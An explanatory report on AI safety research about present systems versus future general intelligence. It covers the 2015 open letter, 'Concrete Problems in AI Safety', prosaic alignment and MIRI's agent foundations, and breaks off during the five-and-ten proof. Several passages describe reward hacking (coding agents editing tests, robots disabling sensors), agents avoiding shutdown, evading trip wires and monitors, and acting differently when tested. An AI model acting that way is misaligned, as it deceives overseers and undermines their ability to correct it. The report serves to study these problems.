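# AI safety research on present systems versus future general intelligence

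## The two framings and where they came from

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or aims that a system itself pursues. People in the field disagree about which systems the research should make safer. Under the present-system framing, researchers choose and judge work by how much it helps make existing systems safer, such as chatbots, coding assistants and self-driving cars. Under the artificial general intelligence (AGI) framing, they do so by how much it helps make future systems safer, specifically those that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work.

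The two framings differ over which systems a safety result should hold for. Suppose a team develops a training method that stops a chatbot from giving out instructions for making weapons. Researchers who use the present-system framing will want to know whether the method works on the chatbots now in use, which an experiment can settle. Those who use the AGI framing will want to know whether it would work on a system that understands the training better than its trainers do. No experiment can settle that directly, because no such system exists to test.

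### Terms

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its makers built it to do, including under unusual conditions. Because it is easy to confuse with capability, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure it separately, using ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. They split reliability into consistency (whether the system behaves the same way on a second run), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety, by which they mean only how bad the consequences are when it fails. To measure consistency of outcome, they run a system several times on each task and score the task (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A system that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds on half its runs scores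 0. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can be consistent without being aligned, like a chatbot that always flatters its users. People can often catch this problem in a present chatbot by reading what it writes. Aligning a superintelligence would be harder in at least this respect, because people could not fully check its work unaided.

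Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. A superintelligence is an AI that can do nearly all of that work far better than the best people.

This report also uses a few terms from machine learning. A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next, and most current chatbots run on one. Pretraining is the first large stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict a vast collection of existing text. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn a high score, called the reward, become more likely. An agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages, without a person directing each step. Reward hacking is getting a high score in training or testing without doing the task the designers wanted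 the score to measure.

### The open letter of 2015

The disagreement is nearly as old as AI research. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces one side of it to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems built for one job, and some came to see talk of general AI as a risk to their respectability. Baum calls people who want attention on radically transformative future AI "futurists", and those who want it on existing and near-term AI "presentists". The disagreement sharpened after 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the futurists a large audience just as a new generation of neural networks was entering products.

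*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was an open letter that people on both sides could sign. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter had over 70 signatories on 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. The total later passed 8,000. Signatories included Bostrom, Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who argued the following year that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. It probably helped that the letter calls for AI systems that do what people want and never mentions superintelligence. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial,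 according to Galef (2015) in *January 2015 Newsletter*.

The division into short term and long term comes from the longer document that accompanied the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Its short-term list covers the labour market, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and computer science research under four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't still behave badly), security (preventing outsiders from manipulating it) and control (keeping people able to correct it once it is running). The long-term list, for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, repeats these four headings.

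Each heading covers a different kind of system in the short term than in the long term. Short-term control is largely about how a car returns steering to its driver, while long-term control is about a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task, and for which avoiding shutdown is therefore a useful step. Short-term verification means proving things about software such as a vehicle's, while long-term verification has to cover systems that rewrite themselves, where Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes it hard to use one formal system to establish the reliability of another of similar strength.

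Under validity, both lists include reward hacking. The short-term example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt repeatedly. The long-term example is a sophisticated agent that manipulates or seizes control of its own reward signal. The agents differ in how capable they are and how much damage they could do, but the failure is the same, so even in 2015 the two lists did not cover separate subjects.

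Russell and colleagues defended the long-term list by comparing it to home insurance. They argued that even a small but non-negligible chance that someone builds such systems justifies a modest investment. That is a fair argument for spending something, but it does little to show which work done now would be relevant to a machine that does not exist.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, found a way to get started. Writing from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, they restated worries about advanced AI as five problems that researchers could study in ordinary machine learning. An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates each of them:

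- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but it cannot ask a person about every object it picks up.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways of mopping, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
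- Distributional shift: the robot brings habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

None of the five problems requires superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left it out because they thought extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation, but they expected the problems to grow as systems gained autonomy and worked in more complicated surroundings.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" looked for general causes of reward hacking instead of blaming each case on a careless designer. One cause is that a measure can stop tracking the goal once a system optimizes hard for that measure. A robot's use of bleach may normally go along with how much it cleans, but a robot that earns reward for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Another cause is that the reward has to exist somewhere physical, in a sensor or a circuit, and an agent with enough reach could tamper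 with it. The paper suggested that in the relatively simple systems of 2016, such failures might not occur, or developers could fix them cheaply. For example, an advertising system with a broken feedback loop loses some revenue until somebody replaces it. The paper predicted worse failures in agents with complicated rewards that act over long periods. It also proposed experiments, including an Atari game in which the agent can alter the score on the screen without changing the real one.

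Amodei and colleagues distinguished their work from more philosophical research on very advanced AI at organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They said that experiments on modern machine learning would probably help with both short-term and long-term risks. This is a claim about transfer, meaning that a finding or method from a weaker system also holds for a more capable one. They had no experiment to support it, and their own proposal for trip wires gives a reason for caution. A trip wire is a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, with an alarm that goes off if the agent exploits it. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent could recognize the trip wire, avoid it, and continue doing harm in less obvious ways. A trip wire that reliably detects cheating in a toy game might therefore fail to detect it in a more capable agent.

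### Near term and long term, taken apart

By this time people commonly sorted the whole field into near-term and long-term concerns. The terms suggest a difference in timing, and some people used them that way. The glossary to the Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, a podcast episode from August 2016, treats short-term problems as those that could arise in the next five to ten years, such as biased programs and disruption to the job market. Both were still problems when that ten-year period ended in August 2026.

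Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels bundle together four separate choices:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to study issues that people understand fairly well or ones that are more speculative.
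- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

Each of these is a spectrum. "Near" and "long" could describe capabilities or impacts, while certainty and extremity are closer to people's motives for picking a topic. Writers switch between them, sometimes within a single definition. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 guide in which the policy researcher Miles Brundage defines an issue as near-term if society is grappling with it today, and long-term if it depends on AI much more advanced than today's.

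The sliding causes misunderstandings. Etzioni answered Bostrom's argument about superhuman AI with survey evidence that experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the argument did not assume it would come soon. Topics can also fall between the two camps. For example, the effects that present-day algorithms might have on inequality or privacy over many decades involve near-term capabilities and long-term impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected such questions.

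A single project can fall on both sides of all four dimensions. Suppose researchers are studying reward hacking by a coding agent. They give the agent a program with a bug and a set of tests that the program fails, and ask it to fix the bug. Sometimes the agent instead edits the tests so that they pass, or writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The researchers count how often this happens, change the training, and count again.

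On capabilities, the agent is a present system that companies already use, but the researchers may care about it because a later system with similar training could do the same thing more skilfully. On impacts, a customer gets broken software this week, and the effects could build up over years if developers keep rewarding agents for results that only look right. On certainty, the edited test file is in the log, which is very strong evidence, but the inference from edited tests to an agent that undermines its overseers is much less certain. On extremity, a typical case takes somebody an afternoon to debug, while the same fault in an agent that writes hospital software, or that does safety research for its own developer, could be very serious.

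The agent, the tests and the counts are the same under these readings, and only the conclusion the researchers want to draw differs. The present-system framing and the AGI framing differ on the capabilities dimension, which concerns the systems a result should hold for. Positions on impacts, certainty and extremity often vary with capabilities but need not. For example, someone who studies today's recommendation algorithms because of what they may do to democracy over fifty years is still working within the present-system framing.

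### Safety for present systems and existential safety

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes how work on present systems could improve existential safety, meaning safety from human extinction. Critch and Krueger judged that the AI systems of 2020 were not capable or widely used enough to pose a risk on that scale, but that solutions to their safety problems could improve existential safety if they generalise to more powerful AI. Methods that make self-driving cars safer, for instance, protect individual lives now and might carry over. Critch and Krueger added that fairness, accountability and other problems that many people do not count as safety could become matters of existential safety once AI has enough influence on the world, in the way that bad government can endanger the public today.

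Critch and Krueger pointed out that a technique that works on present systems but fails on powerful ones could create a false sense of security. In the coding example, researchers might add a monitor that flags edited tests and see the number of flagged cases fall to zero. The agent may have stopped cheating. But if a later agent cheats in ways the monitor misses, its developers will see a clean record and may trust it with more important work as a result, leaving them worse off than if they had no monitor. Critch and Krueger therefore treated the question of which methods generalise as a source of research problems in itself.

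Their judgement that deployed systems posed no existential risk was about the systems of 2020, and someone has to reassess it for each new generation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that AI behaviour undermining human control is already a major practical problem for safety testing, and they also regard it as an early warning of scenarios in which people lose control. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test spoils an evaluation today, so it is hard to classify such behaviour as only a present or only a future safety problem.

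Critch and Krueger also doubted that AGI was the right threshold, because they thought AI could endanger humanity without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. They instead used the concept of "prepotence", roughly the capacity to cause a loss of human control that people could not reverse. A researcher who accepts this will still worry about future systems, but will care less about whether those systems can do everything people can.

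### The official scope and the working scope

Officially, AI safety covers all of these harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They object that the field often works as if only catastrophes from future systems counted, a view they call the Catastrophic Conception. They describe the mismatch using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they apply, and its operative concept, which determines how they sort cases.

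Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect definitions and self-descriptions as evidence of a narrow concept of AI safety. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined machine-learning safety with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described the AI safety problem as a threat to the survival or control of the human species. Sam Bowman's 2022 guide to the field used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people often treat research on algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it. The quotations show that the narrow concept is common among prominent people and organisations, but measuring how much of the field's work follows it would require publication data. More recent agendas look broader. Bengio and colleagues, for example, list child safety and mental health alongside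 biological weapons and loss of control, although a list of priorities is closer to a manifest concept (what people take the term to mean) than to an operative one (how they apply it in practice).

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad concept is better, partly because it fits what the field already does. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text in its pretraining data. They make a similar objection to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, since that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm people, as well as proposals for licensing powerful models.

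Their other argument is practical. A community that ranks projects by how much harm they can expect to prevent should do better than one that ranks all work on present or non-catastrophic harms lower from the start. One worry is that work on catastrophes would then lose out. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not. They want the two groups of researchers to publish in the same venues, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

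The reply is sound, but the comparison is a little lopsided. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a community that already ranks projects by expected harm reduction. Hardly any other rule could reduce harm more, provided that people can estimate that reduction, which is hard to do for future systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that, under the Catastrophic Conception, a researcher who experiments on present models has to add the premise that present and future systems are similar enough for the lessons to carry over. Two teams could run much the same experiments, and the team that already believed in the catastrophic view would be the one to state the premise and have its work accepted as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping. Critch and Krueger had noticed an opposite tendency, in which authors explain work that might matter for existential safety through its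 everyday applications because those are more concrete.

Even if researchers left the premise out of their papers, someone would still have to rely on it. A funder comparing the coding-agent study with a project on biased hiring software has to guess how much the study would reduce harm from later, more powerful agents. That guess depends on how closely those agents will resemble the one in the experiment.

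## The argument that future systems will be built like present ones

One way to make that guess is to ask how developers will build the later agents. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, then finishing a doctorate in learning theory, argued that they might build AGI from techniques they already had. He called this "prosaic" AGI, meaning a system that can do what people do but reveals nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes AGI will be like this. If the assumption is right, researchers can examine the methods that will produce AGI before they can examine AGI itself.

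### Christiano's argument

The argument has four steps. The first is that known techniques might be enough to build AGI. Christiano put the chance at more than 10 percent. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with programs that relied on a theory of how to think. He thought even a small chance was enough for the argument. Powerful AI was most likely to arrive early if known techniques were enough, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if it arrived within fifteen years as if it arrived later.

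Second, nobody would know how to align such a system. Christiano expected developers to train it by reinforcement learning, using a reward that a computer can easily calculate. His example was an automated company rewarded for making a profit. A very capable one could beat human firms at making cheap goods, but also at influencing government policy, manipulating people and extorting money from them. Its shareholders might do well while they controlled its hardware and reward signal, but no known method would get it to represent their interests more fully. People could restrict such systems, but whoever restricted theirs least would gain an economic advantage.

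A commenter later objected that reward is a way of shaping how a system thinks, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a system trained on reward need not end up seeking reward, but he thought this was still very far from knowing which rewards would produce the system people want.

Third, building the system would teach researchers little that helps. Christiano granted that having it in front of them might let them work several times more efficiently, but he did not think it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. Nobody knew how to write the alignment proposals of 2016 as code for any network design, so a lack of detail about the design was not the obstacle.

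Fourth, the work can therefore start now. If researchers cannot do anything useful today, they will be in much the same position when someone builds AGI. If alignment turns out to be very easy, they should be able to solve it quickly and move on.

The third step seems the weakest, because a system built without new ideas can still behave in ways nobody predicted. Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI excludes both new ideas and "unknown unknowns", so the third step follows almost by definition. But his evidence for the first step, the success of learning algorithms, supports only the claim that developers may not need new ideas, and gives little reason to expect the finished system to behave as predicted.

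### The cost of not knowing the details

Researchers in 2016 did not know which design AGI would use, but Christiano argued that this would hinder their work less than one might think. In the extreme case, each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and work on one is useless for the others. Researchers can still put all their effort into the most likely design. If its probability is *p*, then on average they do at least *p* times as much useful work as they would if they knew the design in advance, so knowing it speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*.

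Suppose ten researchers have a year, and there are three candidate designs with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If they knew which design would be built, they would do ten researcher-years of useful work. If they don't know and all work on the most likely design, they average five useful researcher-years, because there is a 50 percent chance that none of their work is useful. Knowing the design would at most double their useful output. If half of the work on one design carried over to the others, the average would rise to 7.5 researcher-years, and knowing the design would multiply their useful output by about 1.3.

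The bound depends on researchers being able to start on the most likely design now. If there is a 60 percent chance that AGI will use a design nobody has thought of, the probabilities of the three candidates fall to 20, 12 and 8 percent, and the factor rises to 5. The bound also depends on the work mattering about equally whichever design is used. If it would matter more for the two less likely designs, the factor could be as high as 3. Finally, the bound treats work on the wrong design as useless, but the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger warned about would make it harmful.

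The bound covers only the value of knowing the design, not the value of having the finished system to experiment on. It is also an average, and half the time all ten researchers would spend their year on the wrong design. They could guard against this by splitting five, three and two across the designs, but then they would average only 3.8 useful researcher-years.

### An AGI framing that uses present methods

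Christiano wanted to use ordinary machine learning to align AGI, including systems far more capable than people. Prosaic alignment therefore belongs to the AGI framing even when all its experiments use present systems.

This means that work in either framing can be theoretical or experimental. Proving that a car's braking software meets its specification is theoretical work on a present system, while testing whether a monitor catches a cheating language model, in order to learn how to supervise AGI, is an experiment for a future one. Agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on idealised agents, also belongs to the AGI framing, but its results are meant to hold however developers build AGI.

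The word "prosaic" can mislead, because some writers now use it for something less ambitious. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a "prosaic view" in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. A chatbot could meet this standard without anyone having learned how to align a superintelligence.

### If the paradigm changes

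In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier argued that a change of paradigm could make present safety work irrelevant. His example was New York in the 1890s, which had more than a hundred thousand horses. Their manure and carcasses threatened public health, and a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove them. When cars replaced the horses, the manure problem disappeared, and exhaust fumes and drunk driving took its place. Collisions with pedestrians were a problem in both periods, but the remedies for a runaway horse are nothing like airbags and traffic lights. So a safety problem can disappear, or it can remain while the old solutions stop working.

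Gauthier listed features of machine learning that could also disappear, including the separation between training a system and using it, learning by small adjustments to a network, and the idea that a system has a discrete task to optimise. He expected most of them to be obsolete within decades and wanted researchers to check whether their questions and solutions would survive the loss of each one.

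Christiano had already given a partial answer in 2016. He thought that even if AGI needs a new idea, it will probably also use many existing techniques, and researchers will have to deal with whatever problems those techniques cause. He also thought that working with a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone sure that a major change was coming. Gauthier accepted that the most philosophical safety research could survive a change of paradigm, but was not convinced that the more technical work would.

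The 1/*p* bound does not settle this, because Gauthier's point is that even the most likely design anyone can name may have a low probability. But his example counts less against the present-system framing, because cleaning the streets in 1890 protected the people who lived there then, whatever came later. Similarly, a method that stops today's coding agents from cheating is useful to today's customers even if AGI is nothing like a coding agent. A researcher who chose the project for the sake of AGI stands to lose the most from a change of paradigm.

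### If the task is infeasible

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that people would first need a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody should be confident that it was infeasible. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, and no argument he had seen came close to doing that.

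He added that infeasibility would be worth discovering. It would mean that researchers could not catch up quickly once prosaic AGI existed, so people would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe. Strong evidence of infeasibility might also be needed to persuade AI developers to choose another approach.

This is a good reason to study the problem, but it gives no reason to expect success. Years of failed attempts would not prove that a solution is infeasible either, so it is unclear what result would persuade developers to stop.

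### Whether the premise has held

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind now plans around a version of Christiano's first step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. It defines that paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithms that make better use of them.

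They considered two ways the assumption could fail. The first is that progress stalls before AI becomes capable of severe harm. They responded that growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency had driven past progress, and that all three could plausibly keep growing at historical rates until 2030. They cited an estimate that a training run in that year could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

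The other possibility is that a new paradigm replaces this one. Shah and colleagues thought this unlikely because companies have already invested heavily in the current paradigm, a large workforce knows how to use it, and no alternative shows similar promise. They conceded that the rising cost of training gives companies a reason to look for something cheaper.

If progress stalled, much of DeepMind's safety plan would become irrelevant, but there would also be much less danger. If a new paradigm took over instead, the laboratory would have to rethink its approach from scratch, as Gauthier had warned. Shah and colleagues concentrated on methods that fit into current AI development, but also thought it worth investing in slower research that could provide more safety, such as agent foundations.

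By late 2026 known techniques had achieved a great deal. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) credit current AI with achievements including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, spending 2.5 and algorithms 3, for a product of 11.25. They see room for a few more orders of magnitude of growth, although high-quality text may run out later this decade.

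Genewein and colleagues also report fairly broad agreement that the present recipe will not reach human-level AGI. That recipe is to pretrain a large network on human-generated data and then fine-tune it, after which the model no longer changes. Researchers are trying to add much longer working memory, the ability to keep learning during use, and better decision-making in interactive settings. Genewein and colleagues call these additions "evolutions" of the paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new architectures, which they consider nearly impossible to predict.

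*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar dispute. Some people think the current paradigm will reach AGI with enough scale and incremental improvements. Critics think it lacks fundamental capacities, such as causal reasoning and an internal model of the world. The paper treats this as an open question. Part of the disagreement is about which improvements count as incremental.

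Whether the paradigm has continued also depends on how broadly one defines it. The 2025 definition would cover almost any system that learns from a lot of data, including one that keeps learning after release. But a system that keeps learning would lack the first feature on Gauthier's list, the separation between training and use. That could matter a great deal for safety, because a laboratory that tests a model before release relies on the model staying much the same afterwards. In 2025 Shah and colleagues set aside a related risk, that a model's goals might drift as it reasons and learns during use, because they judged that kind of reasoning too weak at the time.

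Christiano's forecast of how AI systems would be trained was only partly right. He expected developers to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, but training for the leading systems came to begin with pretraining on text. Reinforcement learning then grew in importance. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning, have begun to take as much computing power as general pretraining, or more.

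Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. He and his colleagues first demonstrated it in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, and developers later used it to train chatbots. This alignment method remained useful after the systems changed, though people could still judge the outputs in both settings.

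### Continuity in inputs and in time

Using the same techniques would help much less if one generation of models were suddenly far more capable than the last. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. Under this assumption, they can test a safety method on each generation and correct it before the next, and they do not need one that would work on an arbitrarily capable system. They explicitly leave the new risks of superintelligence to later research.

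They could tolerate some surprises, as long as these are not too large, frequent or general. A model that suddenly became good at one narrow skill would probably still lack other skills needed to cause severe harm.

Shah and colleagues draw part of their evidence for continuity from the history of technology. Large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard on improvements. Such work splits into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others holding back overall progress. Sudden changes as models grow are a separate body of evidence. Shah and colleagues accept that the historical argument might not apply after a paradigm shift, so their case for continuity depends partly on their first assumption.

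The continuity assumption does not predict how fast progress will be in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, they increase the research effort, and capabilities could leap within months while still growing smoothly relative to the inputs. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an outside group said Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Such a speedup is compatible with the assumption, since the inputs may have grown just as quickly, but it could still make the assumption less useful. Suppose a safety team needs four months to test each new model. If a model arrives every eight months, the team has four months left to fix what it finds. Doubling the pace would leave no time for fixes before the next model arrives.

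Christiano has long expected this combination of smooth progress and little time. In 2021 he told the interviewer Daniel Filan that it would probably take one to five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. He was less sure when the first kind would arrive, and gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of very rapid change within ten years. By November 2026 he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

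### Same techniques, different findings

Even if developers build AGI with today's training methods and more computing power, safety findings from today's models could fail to transfer to it. For example, a later coding agent could come from the same training process as its predecessor and still cheat in ways that a monitor built for the predecessor misses.

A finding can also still apply after techniques change. Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacking in 2016 with an imaginary cleaning robot, and researchers now study it in coding agents that run on language models. Researchers therefore need evidence that a particular finding transfers, not just evidence that the techniques have stayed the same.

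Researchers who agree about present models can disagree about what those models imply about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, asks whether the field moves "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models.

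The second step of Christiano's argument also looks different for present and future systems. In 2016 he saw no way to use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes. Present chatbots carry them out well enough that Hubinger calls most of them aligned, so for them the step now looks too pessimistic. Christiano has not changed his mind much about superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano's picture is close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But by Patel's account, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

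## Theory about idealised agents

Christiano's argument starts from techniques that developers already have. Researchers at MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, thought that safety work for AGI had to start with theory. Agent foundations is based on their view that nobody could yet say what a well-behaved powerful agent would be, even assuming unlimited computing power to run it. They thought experiments on weak systems would not supply the missing concepts, because the experimenters would not know what to look for.

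### Why testing would not be enough

MIRI published its technical agenda in December 2014 with six supporting papers. In 2016 it added "agent foundations" to the title to help distinguish the agenda from a second one, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained why tests alone could not justify trusting a superintelligence. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant. A superintelligence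 could find shortcuts its designers had never imagined, and the damage could be catastrophic. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted both tests and a formal understanding of why a system should behave well.

Such an understanding consists of a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. Researchers can work on the statement now, but the explanation has to wait until somebody has a design.

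Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step in a machine's calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and moves in chess do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which lays out every possible continuation as a tree and works backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree, it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut should produce good moves.

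For general intelligence, the nearest thing to Shannon's tree is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It drops the programs that contradict its observations. It gives each remaining program of ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler environments count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it defines a powerful agent.

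AIXI does not define a well-behaved agent. Its reward arrives as part of its input, and Soares and Fallenstein expected that agents good at maximising such a reward would seize control of the input channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Amodei and colleagues later described the same problem, reward hacking, in their cleaning robot example. More computing power would only make the agent better at it.

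AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and can hold the whole game in mind. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it. They sort the resulting difficulties into four overlapping problems:

- Decision theory: how an agent should choose when its choice is just another fact about the world.
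- Embedded world-models: how it can represent a world too big to fit in its head.
- Robust delegation: how it can create a more intelligent successor that still serves the original goals.
- Subsystem alignment: how it can keep its own parts from working against it. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might set up a subsystem to make money, and the subsystem might propose profitable plans that destroy the world.

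### Rockets and cannonballs

To outsiders, the problems that MIRI chose looked remote from any real AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, defended the choice in 2018 with a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus or Newtonian physics. A mathematician there worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. She imagines an ideal cannonball fired on a perfectly round Earth without air, and tries to find a speed and angle at which it would circle the planet forever. A sceptic objects that nobody plans to fire rockets from cannons. She agrees, but replies that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so if nobody can solve it, nobody is close to plotting that course.

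The story explains well why a researcher might pick an unrealistic problem on purpose. It is weaker as evidence that the strategy will work, because the reader already knows that Newton's laws were there to find, and nobody knows whether intelligence has laws like that. The dialogue also doesn't explain why engineers couldn't launch some rockets and learn from the misses. Ruling out this kind of trial and error for AI requires Soares and Fallenstein's premise that a superintelligence might resist correction and do catastrophic damage.

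### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant's simplest example is an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent cares only about money, so it should take the $10. To work that out, it seems to need to know what would happen if it took each note. But it will take only one, and if it can study its own program, it may be able to tell which. It would then have to reason about an action it knows it will not take.

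The usual tools, probability theory and formal logic, don't give a useful answer here. In probability theory, the expected value of an action depends on the probability of each outcome given that action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the expected value of taking it means dividing zero by zero. Formal logic counts "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false, so every claim about what would happen if the agent took the $10 comes out true.

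Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that decides by proof. It has its own source code and that of a very simple universe, which pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. For a long but limited time, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This procedure looks safe because the real payoffs are $5 and $10.

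Now let *S* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that *S* has a proof, and that the agent has time to find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. In that case *S* is true. The first half is true because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and logic counts any "if" statement with a false first part as true.
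3. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The agent can prove this too, because steps 1 and 2 use only the source code of the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. In symbols, □(□*S* → *S*) → □*S*, where □ means "it is provable that".
5. Therefore *S* is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

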